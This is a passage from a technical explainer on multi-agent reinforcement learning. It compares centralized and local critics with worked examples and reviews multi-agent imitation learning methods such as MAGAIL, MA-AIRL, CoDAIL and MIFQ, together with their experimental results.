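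$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\nabla\log\pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}_{h_i,a_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big]\nabla\log\pi_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\nabla\log\pi_i\big]$$

The left side is the gradient with a centralized critic, and the right side is the gradient with a local critic. The local critic averages over the teammates while it learns values, whereas with a centralized critic this averaging happens during the policy updates.

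In a two-action game, for example, agents A and B earn +1 if they choose the same side and −1 if they don't. B goes left 60% of the time, so A's local value is $0.6-0.4=0.2$ for left and −0.2 for right. The centralized critic assigns +1 to a match and −1 to a mismatch. Suppose A currently chooses each side half the time, and a single parameter sets its log-odds of going left. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is +0.5 when A goes left and −0.5 when it goes right.

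| A, B | Probability | Update with centralized critic | Update with local critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| L, R | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| R, L | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| R, R | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Both columns average +0.1, so both critics move A towards left at the same average rate. The centralized critic captures the +1 value of matching, but A can only choose left or right, not whether it matches B. The benefit of each choice depends on how often B makes the same one.

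This matters most when the best joint action is risky. In the Climb Game, an example Lyu and colleagues use, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If the agents start by choosing at random, agent 1 earns an average of about −6.3 from the first action, −7.7 from the second and 3.7 from the third. Agent 2 also does best with the third. Over 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on the third action, which pays 5 when both choose it. A single controller that chose both actions always learned to choose the pair that pays 11.

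In the Climb Game, the centralized critic's table already contained the entry for 11. Lowe and colleagues had written that a centralized critic could make it easier for their agents to learn coordinated behaviour, but the game shows why the critic's extra information alone does not guarantee this. For Jeon and colleagues' explanation of MA-DAAC, this means a centralized critic may help agents learn to coordinate faster but is unlikely to be the source of their coordination.

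### Why the centralized critic adds noise

In the table above, the local critic gives an update of +0.1 every time. The centralized critic gives +0.5 in 60% of trials and −0.5 in the other 40%, which moves A the wrong way. The average of 100 such updates still has a standard error of about 0.05, half the size of the true gradient.

The general formula, leaving out a constant factor, is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\text{central}}]-\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\text{local}}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big)\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_i\rVert^2\Big]$$

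Here $\hat g$ is the update from one sample. The right side cannot be negative, so updates from a converged centralized critic are at least as noisy as those from a converged local one. In the matching game, the joint value has variance 0.96 once A's action is fixed, and the squared gradient factor is 0.25. Their product, 0.24, is the variance of the centralized column.

COMA's baseline would not help here. Whichever side B takes, A's two options are worth +1 and −1, so their average is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The baseline removes noise when a teammate's action raises or lowers the value of all A's options together, as B's stumble did, but not when that action determines which option is better.

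Teammates' observations also add noise. In Lyu and colleagues' Guess Game, each of two agents observes a random bit and tries to guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. Neither agent has any basis for its guess, so a local critic correctly values every choice at zero. A centralized critic's value also depends on the other agent's bit, which the acting agent cannot observe. That value is 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Its variance is therefore 50, but the variation doesn't help the agent learn which guess to make.

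Lowe and colleagues had argued the opposite, that including the other agents' actions in the critic reduces the variance of the gradient. In their example, $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and in their proof the team earns a reward of 1 only if everyone chooses 1. A gradient estimate from one trial then points in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, or about one time in a thousand for ten agents. But in a one-step game, an exact centralized critic returns the same reward, so it leaves that probability unchanged. Exact local critics would produce a small gradient in the right direction whenever at least one agent chose 1, which for ten agents happens in all but one of the 1,024 possible outcomes. However, exact local critics are hard to obtain because the team succeeds so rarely.

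Noise can sometimes help. If A and B both choose sides at random, exact local critics assign left and right the same value, so neither agent changes its policy. The noisy updates from a centralized critic would soon push them towards one side or the other. In practice, errors in a learned local critic would probably do the same.

These proofs cover stochastic policies that learn from fresh experience. MADDPG uses deterministic actors and a replay buffer, so the results apply to it less directly. The theory also assumes exact critics, so it may understate the benefit of MADDPG's protection against outdated records.

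### What a critic loses if it receives only the state

Many centralized critics take the true state of the environment as input instead of the agents' histories. The state is compact and often available in a simulator, but the actors choose actions based on their histories. Many different histories can lead to the same state, and a state-only critic has to give them all the same value.

Dec-Tiger is a standard test problem where this goes wrong. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and two agents can either listen or open a door. When they listen, the team loses 2 points and each agent hears the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. If both agents open the safe door, the team gains 20 points. It loses 50 if both open the tiger's door and 100 if they open different doors.

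Lyu and colleagues calculate values for agents that listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. At the start, joint listening is worth −16.175, because the two listens bring a total reward of −4 and opening the doors brings −12.175 on average. A state-only critic gives −18.175. The state does not include how often the agents have listened, and two of every three actions under this policy are listens. The critic's equation therefore gives another listen a probability of two-thirds at every step, which results in an average of three listens instead of two.

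The error can be much larger. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, the right door is safe with a probability of about 99.9%, and opening it together yields a reward of 19.93 on average. Even after the penalty for one more listen, the agents can expect a large positive return. The state-only critic still assigns listening a value of −18.175, because the tiger's position is the same as before. Its estimate doesn't change when listening makes the agents better informed, so it gives them no incentive to gather information.

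The original theory of COMA has the same problem. Its convergence proof uses a critic that takes the state as input, and Lyu and colleagues point out that the proof holds only if the agents observe the full state. Amato calls state-only critics unsound for general Dec-POMDPs, although they work well when little of the state is hidden from the agents.

Giving the critic both the joint history and the state fixes this problem. Averaging $Q(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})$ over the states possible after a history gives exactly $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$, so the average gradient is correct again. In theory, this critic has the noisiest updates of the unbiased critics, because its value also varies with a state that the actors cannot observe. Lyu and colleagues still recommend it as the default for unfamiliar tasks, because the state makes values easier to learn while the history keeps them correct.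 In their experiments, these benefits usually outweighed the extra noise.

### How the critics compared in experiments

The two papers compare critics on a wide range of tasks, mostly with 20 runs per method. This table covers local and centralized critics that both received histories.

| Task | What the agents have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go Together, Merge, Small Box Pushing, StarCraft | Various cooperative tasks | About the same |
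| Dec-Tiger | Listen, then open the same door | Local critics did better |
| Cleaner | Split up to cover two paths through a maze | Local critics did better |
| Antipodal, Cross, Find Treasure | Reach targets, mostly without colliding | Local critics were more reliable |
| Capture Target | Catch a moving target at the same moment | Centralized critics fell behind as the grid grew |
| Move Box | Push a box together to a near target (+10) or a far one (+100) | Both settled for +10 |

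Agents trained with a centralized critic failed in both Dec-Tiger and Cleaner. In Dec-Tiger, they stopped listening and opened a door they had settled on in advance. In Cleaner, both agents took the longer path and neglected the shorter one. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, which keep each agent's policy shifting and make plans that need precise cooperation look worse than they are. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of noise. For example, a larger grid in Capture Target makes the updates noisier and also makes the centralized critic harder to learn.

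State-only critics had mixed results. In a task where robots had to recycle large objects together, no critic got them to cooperate as needed. In Move Box, only the state-only critic led the agents to the far target, which carried a reward of +100. Its bias happened to push them out of the trap, so the result was more luck than a reason to use this critic. Critics with both history and state had a clear advantage in Predator and Prey, particularly late in training.

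The more important finding may be that the choice of critic often made little difference. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, many of which have limited partial observability. In StarCraft, an agent cannot observe distant units, but those units rarely affect what it should do next. An agent can therefore do well by reacting to its latest observation, and a state-only critic loses little. When Lyu and colleagues tested COMA with different critics, the state-only version did best in most StarCraft scenarios. They make the same point about the simulated tasks on which Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG. Good results on such tasks helped to make state-only critics standard, but they are weak evidence of how these critics perform on problems in which agents must gather and remember information.

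### The practical case for centralized critics

All the proofs assume exact critics, but in practice critics have to learn while the policies change, which gives the centralized critic an advantage. Suppose B in the matching game shifts from going left 60% of the time to 30%. The joint values are still +1 and −1, so the centralized critic needs no correction, and A's average update turns towards right at once. The local critic has to learn that the value of left has fallen from 0.2 to −0.4, and until its estimate turns negative, it keeps pushing A towards left.

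The centralized critic's targets are also steadier. In this game, the same pair of actions always produces the same reward, so the centralized critic can learn all four values in a few trials. The local critic has to average rewards of +1 and −1 for the same action. Lowe and colleagues' intuition about variance is therefore correct for learning the critic, though not for updating the actor with a critic that has already converged.

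Lyu and colleagues describe the choice between local and centralized critics as a trade-off between bias and variance. A local critic tends to give steady updates based on outdated values, while a centralized one gives more accurate values but noisier updates. They expect centralized critics to learn more stably with a moderate number of agents, but the critic's input grows at least in proportion to the team, and so does the potential noise. They suggest starting with local critics for larger systems and for tasks where agents rarely need to consider what the others are doing.

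Researchers still cite non-stationarity as a reason to use centralized critics. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes accounting for other agents' actions through a centralized critic as essential in non-stationary environments. Researchers have also trained teams of language models with a shared critic.

### MAPPO and independent PPO

MADDPG and COMA themselves are no longer widely used, according to Amato, because newer methods tend to do better. One of the most popular successors is MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO. For each agent, it maximises

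$$\min\big(\rho_i A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i\mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i\mid h_i)}$$

If an action turned out better than expected, $A$ is positive and the update makes the action more likely. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the agent gains nothing by making it more than 1.2 times as likely in one round of updates. The critic $V$ estimates the return from the current situation without taking the actions as input, and $A$ compares what happened with that estimate:

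$$A = r + \gamma V(\mathbf{h}') - V(\mathbf{h})$$

Independent PPO replaces $V(\mathbf{h})$ with a local estimate $V_i(h_i)$. This makes no difference in the matching game. Both methods compare the actual reward, +1 or −1, with the same average, so both updates contain the noise from B's choice. In the proofs, part of the local critic's benefit comes from averaging over the teammates' actions, which independent PPO does not do when it uses the observed reward. This may help explain why the two methods often perform alike.

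Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had reported that independent PPO far outperformed MAPPO on StarCraft's corridor map. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that this gap largely disappeared with careful implementation. On the same map, MAPPO had a median win rate of 100% or 98.4%, depending on the critic's input, and independent PPO had 98.4%. The two were close on most of the 23 maps. The clearest exception was a battle of 27 marines against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8% or 85.9% of games and independent PPO won 69.5%.

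Hanabi gives the best evidence for a centralized critic. In this cooperative card game, players can see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.00 and MAPPO 23.89. The order reversed with three players, and the gap widened as the group grew:

| Players | MAPPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 |
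| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 |

This contradicts the expectation that local critics cope better with larger teams. The likely reason is that a Hanabi player's own view leaves out so much that a local critic struggles to estimate the score at all, so the centralized critic's easier value learning outweighs any extra noise. The result is still consistent with the equal-gradient proof, which applies only after both critics have converged.

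Yu and colleagues' tests on simulated football cannot show whether a centralized critic helps, because each player already observes the full state, which makes MAPPO and independent PPO identical. In the speaker-and-listener task, independent PPO did slightly worse than MAPPO.

A centralized critic does not have to receive all available information. Lowe and colleagues suggested limiting each critic to agents in a certain neighbourhood, and later methods select inputs by attention or distance. Yu and colleagues tested a milder restriction in StarCraft by removing redundant information from the critic's input. With shorter training, the median win rate on one hard map was 75.0% with the trimmed input and 18.8% with the full input. On another, it was 51.6% with the trimmed input and 28.1% with the full input. Results varied widely between runs on both maps, and on most of the easier maps win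 rates were similar with either input.

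## One discriminator per agent: MAGAIL and the methods that followed

MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO learn from a reward that a designer specifies. When a team learns from demonstrations, the reward comes from discriminators, and a centralized critic can help the agents coordinate only if that reward depends on coordination. MAGAIL, introduced by Song and colleagues in 2018, combines a centralized critic with one discriminator per agent. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MAGAIL and its successor, MA-AIRL, as the basis of many later methods.

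### MAGAIL's objective and its three designs

Single-agent GAIL trains the learner to match the expert's visitation distribution. For teams, Song and colleagues assume that the experts are in a Nash equilibrium under some unknown rewards. If those rewards allow only one equilibrium, recovering them and training the learners on them amounts to a separate matching problem for each agent. In agent $i$'s problem, learner $i$ replaces expert $i$ in the expert team, and the goal is to keep the team's visitation distribution the same.

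Solving that problem directly would require the other experts to play alongside a half-trained learner, which recordings cannot do. MAGAIL therefore compares the expert team with a team made up entirely of learners:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D_1,\dots,D_N}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log D_i(s,a_i)\Big]$$

Here, as before, $D_i$ is high for expert behaviour.

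Song and colleagues prove that the experts' joint policy solves both matching problems. But their proof uses discriminators that take the state and all agents' actions, while $D_i(s,a_i)$ takes the state and only agent $i$'s action. Each $D_i$ therefore compares only marginal distributions, as in the coin game, so the guarantee does not extend to experts who share a hidden signal.

The designer can also build assumptions about the agents' rewards into the discriminators. If the agents are fully cooperative, MAGAIL can use a single joint discriminator that gives every agent the same reward. If the designer assumes nothing about how the rewards are related, each agent gets a local discriminator and its own reward.

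The third design is for two opponents whose rewards always add up to zero. An expert should do at least as well against a learner as against another expert. The discriminator therefore learns to give player 1 a high reward when a recording of expert 1 is paired with learner 2's behaviour, and a low reward when learner 1 is paired with expert 2.

Researchers still distinguish between joint and local discriminators, and they disagree about which a team needs. *DecompGAIL* (2025) presents both as standard options. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) states that the discriminator must evaluate joint behaviour.

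### The training loop and MACK

MAGAIL follows GAIL's training loop, with a discriminator, a critic and an actor for each agent. The learners act together, the discriminators train on equal batches of learner and expert data, and the critics and actors then train on the discriminators' rewards.

Those last updates use MACK (multi-agent actor-critic with Kronecker factors), an algorithm from the same paper. MACK follows the natural gradient, which accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's output. Computing it exactly would require inverting a very large matrix, so MACK approximates that matrix with products of smaller ones.

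For each agent, MACK compares the rewards over the next $k$ steps with a critic's estimate:

$$A_i=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{i,t+j}+\gamma^k V_i(s_{t+k},\mathbf{a}_{-i})-V_i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

The critic $V_i$ takes as input all agents' observations and the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$, but not agent $i$'s own action. It can therefore reduce noise without changing the average update, as COMA's baseline does. With local discriminators, agent $i$'s immediate reward doesn't depend on its teammates' current actions, so knowing those actions can help predict only later rewards.

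Unlike MADDPG, MACK computes its targets without the other agents' policies and handles discrete actions without an extra approximation.

### Joint against local discriminators in MAGAIL's experiments

Song and colleagues tested MAGAIL on four of the small simulated tasks that Lowe and colleagues had used for MADDPG. Two were cooperative. In one, three agents had to cover three landmarks, and in the other, a speaker directed a listener. The experts in these two tasks followed a hand-derived formula. The learners had 100 to 400 demonstrations of 50 timesteps each and started from policies trained by behavioural cloning.

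The table shows average rewards, where higher is better. "One at a time" means that single-agent GAIL trained each agent alongside clones of the other experts, and the separately trained agents then played together.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | One at a time | MAGAIL, local | MAGAIL, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks (expert −13.50) | 100 | −56.82 | −55.01 | −50.00 | −46.66 |
| | 200 | −43.10 | −39.21 | −25.61 | −23.10 |
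| | 300 | −35.66 | −29.89 | −24.10 | −21.53 |
| | 400 | −25.83 | −18.76 | −15.55 | −15.30 |
| Speaker and listener (expert −6.22) | 100 | −21.25 | −20.28 | −18.68 | −15.65 |
| | 200 | −13.25 | −11.06 | −8.06 | −7.11 |
| | 300 | −11.37 | −10.51 | −8.16 | −7.11 |
| | 400 | −10.00 | −9.44 | −7.34 | −7.09 |

The joint discriminator did slightly better in all eight comparisons. Only one gap, for the speaker and listener with 100 demonstrations, is larger than two standard errors. The joint design also changes two things at once, giving the discriminator more information and all agents the same reward. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to the assumption of a shared reward. The experts' formula probably left little hidden coordination for a joint discriminator to detect.

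Training the agents together made a bigger difference than using a joint discriminator. With 200 demonstrations of the landmark task, MAGAIL with local discriminators scored 13.6 points more than agents trained one at a time, and a joint discriminator added another 2.5. MAGAIL's agents adapt to the partners they will actually have, while agents trained one at a time adapt to clones and then have to work with partners that behave differently. MACK's centralized critic may also account for some of the gain.

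In the two competitive tasks, local discriminators tended to do better. Against cloned predators, a prey trained with local discriminators scored −85.0, and one trained with a joint discriminator scored −91.4. An advantage for local discriminators is plausible because a shared reward makes little sense for opponents, but this difference is smaller than one standard error.

In another experiment, two-legged walkers carried a long plank. The ten demonstrations came from flat ground with heavy weights, but the learners had to cross bumpy ground with lighter ones. Walkers trained by behavioural cloning used too much force and failed in 39.8% of runs, usually because the plank fell or bounced off. Those trained by MAGAIL with a joint discriminator failed in 26.2%. MAGAIL's learners practised on the bumpy ground, whereas the cloned walkers only copied actions suited to flat ground.

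### MA-AIRL: recovering a reward that outlasts training

When MAGAIL succeeds completely, the learners behave exactly like the experts, and every discriminator outputs 0.5. A reward based on that output is the same for every action, so an engineer could not use it to train new agents or to retrain the old ones in a changed environment.

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with MA-AIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. MA-AIRL gives each discriminator a fixed structure:

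$$D_i=\frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i)+q_i(a_i\mid s)}$$

Here $q_i(a_i\mid s)$ is the probability that learner $i$'s current policy takes the action, and $f_i$ is a learned function. The learner's reward is

$$\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)=f_i-\log q_i(a_i\mid s)$$

Suppose an expert goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the learner has copied it perfectly. The discriminator's output then has to be 0.5 for both actions, which requires $\exp(f_i)=q_i$. So $f_i$ is $\log 0.8$, about −0.22, for left and $\log 0.2$, about −1.61, for right. The discriminator no longer distinguishes the expert from the learner, but $f_i$ is still higher for left, the action the expert prefers.

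This preference is not yet a reward, because an expert may choose an action for what it leads to later. Many reward functions also explain the same behaviour. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, doesn't change which policies are best. Over an endless episode, the added terms cancel except for the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

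The agents cannot affect the starting state $s_0$, so the extra reward gives them no reason to act differently. This addition is called reward shaping. To separate it from the reward itself, MA-AIRL splits $f_i$ into two learned parts:

$$f_i=g_i(s,a_i)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s)$$

The function $g_i$ estimates the reward, and $h_i$ accounts for the shaping. In the single-agent version of the method, under suitable assumptions, these functions recover the true reward and the value of each state up to a constant.

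#### An equilibrium that allows mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response, so one poor choice in the demonstrations would contradict the assumption that the experts are in equilibrium. Yu, Song and Ermon replace this assumption with the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a one-step game, this is the distribution of joint actions that results after the agents have taken many turns revising their actions. At each turn, an agent picks action $a_i$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\, r_i(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}))$, given the others' current actions. When $\lambda$ is zero, the choices are uniformly random, and as $\lambda$ grows, they approach best responses.

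Suppose the pillar game gives a reward of 1 for matching sides and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=1$, each agent matches the other's side with probability $e/(e+1)$, so in equilibrium they match about 73% of the time, although each goes left only half the time. With $\lambda=5$, they match 99.3% of the time. This equilibrium can therefore describe experts who share a hidden signal.

MA-AIRL's derivation keeps that dependence. It fits the rewards by maximising the probability of each expert's action given what the other experts did at the same timestep, which requires joint expert samples. In the published algorithm, however, $D_i$ takes only the state, agent $i$'s own action and the next state, and the policies $q_i(a_i\mid s)$ are independent of each other. MA-AIRL would therefore have the same problem in the original coin game as any other method with local discriminators.

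#### How well it worked

With 200 demonstrations of the landmark task, MA-AIRL scored −47.5 and MAGAIL −52.8, compared with −43.2 for the experts. Both methods matched the experts almost exactly in the speaker-and-listener task. Their recovered rewards differed more, with linear correlations to the true reward in the landmark task of 0.88 for MA-AIRL and 0.56 for MAGAIL. MAGAIL's correlation started high and fell during training, as the theory predicts.

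Later tests were less favourable to MA-AIRL. When Liu and colleagues ran it on a predator-prey task, its total reward differed from the demonstrators' by 279.5 on average, compared with 100.7 for random agents and 15.8 for MAGAIL.

### CoDAIL: conditioning on what the others will do

MAGAIL and MA-AIRL both train policies that act independently given the state. Liu and colleagues drop this restriction in CoDAIL by writing the joint policy as

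$$\pi(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)=\pi_i(a_i\mid s,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\;\pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)$$

An agent doesn't know the others' actions when it chooses its own, so each agent learns an opponent model, $\sigma_i(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)$, which predicts the actions of all the others, including teammates. It trains this model by supervised learning on the others' actions in earlier trials. When acting, it samples a prediction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_{-i}$ from the model and chooses its own action given that prediction.

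Each agent also has a discriminator that takes the state and everyone's actions. Expert examples use the recorded joint actions, while learner examples combine the agent's own action with its prediction of the others' actions. Agents don't need access to each other's policies, so they can train separately as long as they can observe what the others did.

This comparison can fail in the coin game. Suppose agent 1 predicts left half the time and right half the time, and always goes to the side it predicted. Its action and prediction then form (L, L) half the time and (R, R) half the time, exactly like the expert data. The discriminator outputs 0.5, although the real agents still match only half the time. This happens because the discriminator compares the experts' paired actions with agent 1's action and its prediction of its partner's action, rather than with the action the partner actually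 takes.

In most tasks, the state contains clues about what the other agents will do, so predictions can be useful. Liu and colleagues compared CoDAIL with NC-DAIL, a version that also has joint-action discriminators but uses independent policies. All methods had 200 demonstrations. The table shows the average absolute difference between the learners' and demonstrators' total rewards, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of their positions, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

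| Task | Reward gap, NC-DAIL | Reward gap, CoDAIL | KL divergence, NC-DAIL | KL divergence, CoDAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | 0.69 | 0.63 | 38.0 | 6.4 |
| Landmarks | 6.91 | 6.25 | 16.2 | 9.0 |
| Keep-away | 1.81 | 0.27 | 46.6 | 3.1 |
| Predator-prey | 27.61 | 10.46 | 16.7 | 8.6 |

The reward gap shrank clearly only in the two competitive tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that conflicting goals lead to more complicated interactions. The positions matched better in all four tasks, but those figures come from a single random seed.

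The gap also grows when learners outperform the demonstrators, so a smaller gap does not always mean a better team. In the landmark task, the demonstrators scored −178.6, CoDAIL −183.8 and NC-DAIL −171.7, so NC-DAIL did the task better even though CoDAIL's score was closer to the demonstrators'.

The demonstrators had also trained with the same kind of opponent models, which may have favoured CoDAIL. If they had trained without such models, independent policies might have copied their behaviour as well as CoDAIL.

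### Copulas: separating each agent's habits from the dependence between them

CoDAIL needs a separate opponent model for each agent, and in a large team these models overlap heavily. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that the models can also contradict one another, because they aren't required to describe the same joint policy. They instead model the dependence between agents once for the whole team, using a copula, which financial analysts use to model how risks move together.

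The method first converts each action to a percentile, $u_i=F_i(a_i\mid s)$, where $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution of agent $i$'s actions. If robot A usually steps between 10 and 50 centimetres to the left, a percentile of 0.9 means an unusually large step for A. On their own, each agent's percentiles are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The copula density $c$ describes how they occur together:

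$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\;\cdot\;c(u_1,\dots,u_N\mid s)$$

If the agents act independently, $c$ equals 1 everywhere. If the robots always take large steps together, $c$ is high where both percentiles are high. Shuffling one expert's actions relative to the other's within the same state would leave the policies $\pi_i$ unchanged but remove the information in $c$.

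The program first fits each agent's own distribution, then freezes those distributions and fits the copula. Training both at once worked poorly because the copula depends on percentiles that keep changing until the individual distributions settle. To generate actions, the program draws one set of percentiles for the whole team, which serves as the shared coin, and converts each percentile back into an action.

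This separation lets the model handle the replacement of one team member. If a substitute joins a football team and plays the same role, the model can use the substitute's own distribution and keep the copula.

### Inverse factorized Q-learning

The adversarial methods train discriminators and policies against each other, which can make learning unstable. When Liu and colleagues changed the ratio of discriminator to policy updates from 1:1 to 2:1 in one test, CoDAIL's reward gap in the landmark task rose from 6 to more than 1,100.

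A single-agent method called IQ-Learn avoids this contest by learning one function, $Q(s,a)$, that determines both the policy and the reward:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a),\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

If left has a value of 2 and right a value of 1, for example, the policy goes left 73% of the time. Training then solves a single maximisation problem:

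$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

The first term raises the reward for what the experts did. The second keeps the method from raising every value. In a single-step game, the objective reduces to the average of $\log\pi(a)$ over the expert's actions, which is behavioural cloning. In longer tasks, the term $V(s')$ also includes the value of the state that each action leads to.

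Applying IQ-Learn to a whole team at once would require a sum over all joint actions, while applying it to each agent separately ignores what the agents have in common. Bui, Mai and Nguyen, in *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, presented a compromise called MIFQ in 2024. Each agent has a local function $Q_i(o_i,a_i)$ and a corresponding value $V_i(o_i)$. Two mixing networks combine these into values for the team:

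$$Q^{\text{tot}}=-M_Q(-Q_1,\dots,-Q_N),\qquad V^{\text{tot}}=M_V(V_1,\dots,V_N)$$

Two more networks take the global state and set the weights of the mixing networks. These weights are never negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. As a result, the best joint policy consists of each agent's best local policy. After training, the agents act on their own observations, without the mixing networks.

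The mixing networks also use convex activation functions, which bend only upwards. Bui and colleagues prove that, with this restriction, the objective is strictly concave in the local Q-values for given mixing weights. It therefore has a single peak, with no lower ones where training could get stuck.

In the coin game, this single peak is a disadvantage. Swapping left and right for both agents leaves the expert data unchanged, so swapping them in the best set of Q-values must give an equally good set. Only one best set exists, so the swap must leave it unchanged. Left and right therefore have equal values, and each agent chooses between them independently with equal probability. A joint discriminator with a suitable reward could at least have let the agents settle on one side.

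Bui and colleagues tested MIFQ on SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft benchmark that varies the units and starting positions. MAPPO-trained experts supplied 4,096 demonstrations per task. The table shows win rates for ten-against-ten battles, which are named after the type of army. "Summed" means the method added the local values instead of passing them through mixing networks.

| Battle | Expert | Cloning | MAGAIL | Separate IQ-Learn | Summed | MIFQ |
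|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 90.3% | 5.5% | 28.3% | 16.6% | 38.3% | 77.3% |
| Terran | 81.7% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 14.1% | 35.9% | 72.7% |
| Zerg | 76.3% | 9.4% | 31.2% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 59.4% |

MIFQ agents and separately trained IQ-Learn agents use the same kind of information when they act, so the large difference between them must come from training, where MIFQ combines the agents' values and uses the global state. This supports centralized training, although MIFQ's mechanism differs from a centralized critic that scores joint actions.

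The comparison with MAGAIL is less certain. In these experiments, MAGAIL scored −78.7 on the simple speaker-and-listener task and behavioural cloning scored −27.5. Song and colleagues, however, had found MAGAIL better than cloning on this kind of task at every number of demonstrations they tested. MAGAIL is evidently sensitive to how researchers set it up, so some of MIFQ's lead may reflect a weak baseline. MIFQ had no clear advantage on the simple tasks, and cloning beat it on two of the three. It also fell short of the experts and struggled in the largest StarCraft battles.

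### Multi-agent inverse Q-learning with marginalized critics

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, also build on IQ-Learn, but their method, MAMQL, does not assume that the agents share a goal. Each agent has its own reward and a critic that averages over what the others may do:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big]$$

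This is the average from Lyu and colleagues' proof. MAMQL learns it directly, and each agent picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\bar Q_i(s,a_i))$. The agent can compute these probabilities without knowing what the other agents will do.

Training needs an estimate of the value of the next state, which depends on every agent's actions. At an intersection with four cars, each with three possible speed changes, an exact calculation for one car would have to cover 27 combinations of the other cars' actions. MAMQL instead uses the next state in the recording. That state resulted from the other experts' actions, so the estimate is biased until the learners behave like the experts. The recorded state also gives each agent indirect evidence of the experts' coordination, much as a visible collision does for a local discriminator.

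Haynam and colleagues compared MAMQL with two versions of IQ-Learn on three tasks. One version has critics that take all agents' actions, and the other trains each agent separately. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour or stand on purple gems at the same time to earn six times as much. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup together. In the intersection task, four cars have to cross without colliding. The datasets contained 20,000 environment steps for Gems, 2,000 for Overcooked and 70,000 for the intersection task.

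| Task | Expert | Separate IQ-Learn | Joint-action IQ-Learn | MA-AIRL | MAMQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems, reward per agent | 14.42 | 8.65 | 11.45 | 2.04 | 13.05 |
| Overcooked | 24.3 | 0 | 8.48 | 0.01 | 13.23 |
| Intersection | 1.72 | −1.14 | 0.31 | −1.62 | 1.71 |

MAMQL also converged faster than the joint-action version, after 13,000, 4,000 and 10,000 episodes rather than 45,000, 31,000 and 43,000. In Gems, the joint-action agents went only for purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also picked up their own gems on the way.

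These results show that agents can coordinate well when their critics don't take the other agents' actions as input, and that adding those actions can make learning harder. Separately trained IQ-Learn agents have critics with the same inputs as MAMQL's, yet they never completed a soup, so the difference must lie in how the agents trained. The experiments don't isolate the effect of each part of that training, so they don't show that averaging alone produced the gain.

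All the experts were simulated, and the largest of the three tasks had four agents. The original tests of MAGAIL and MA-AIRL were on a similar scale, but Jeon and colleagues used local discriminators to train teams of up to 16 agents.

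## MA-DAAC: both devices together, with 8 to 16 agents

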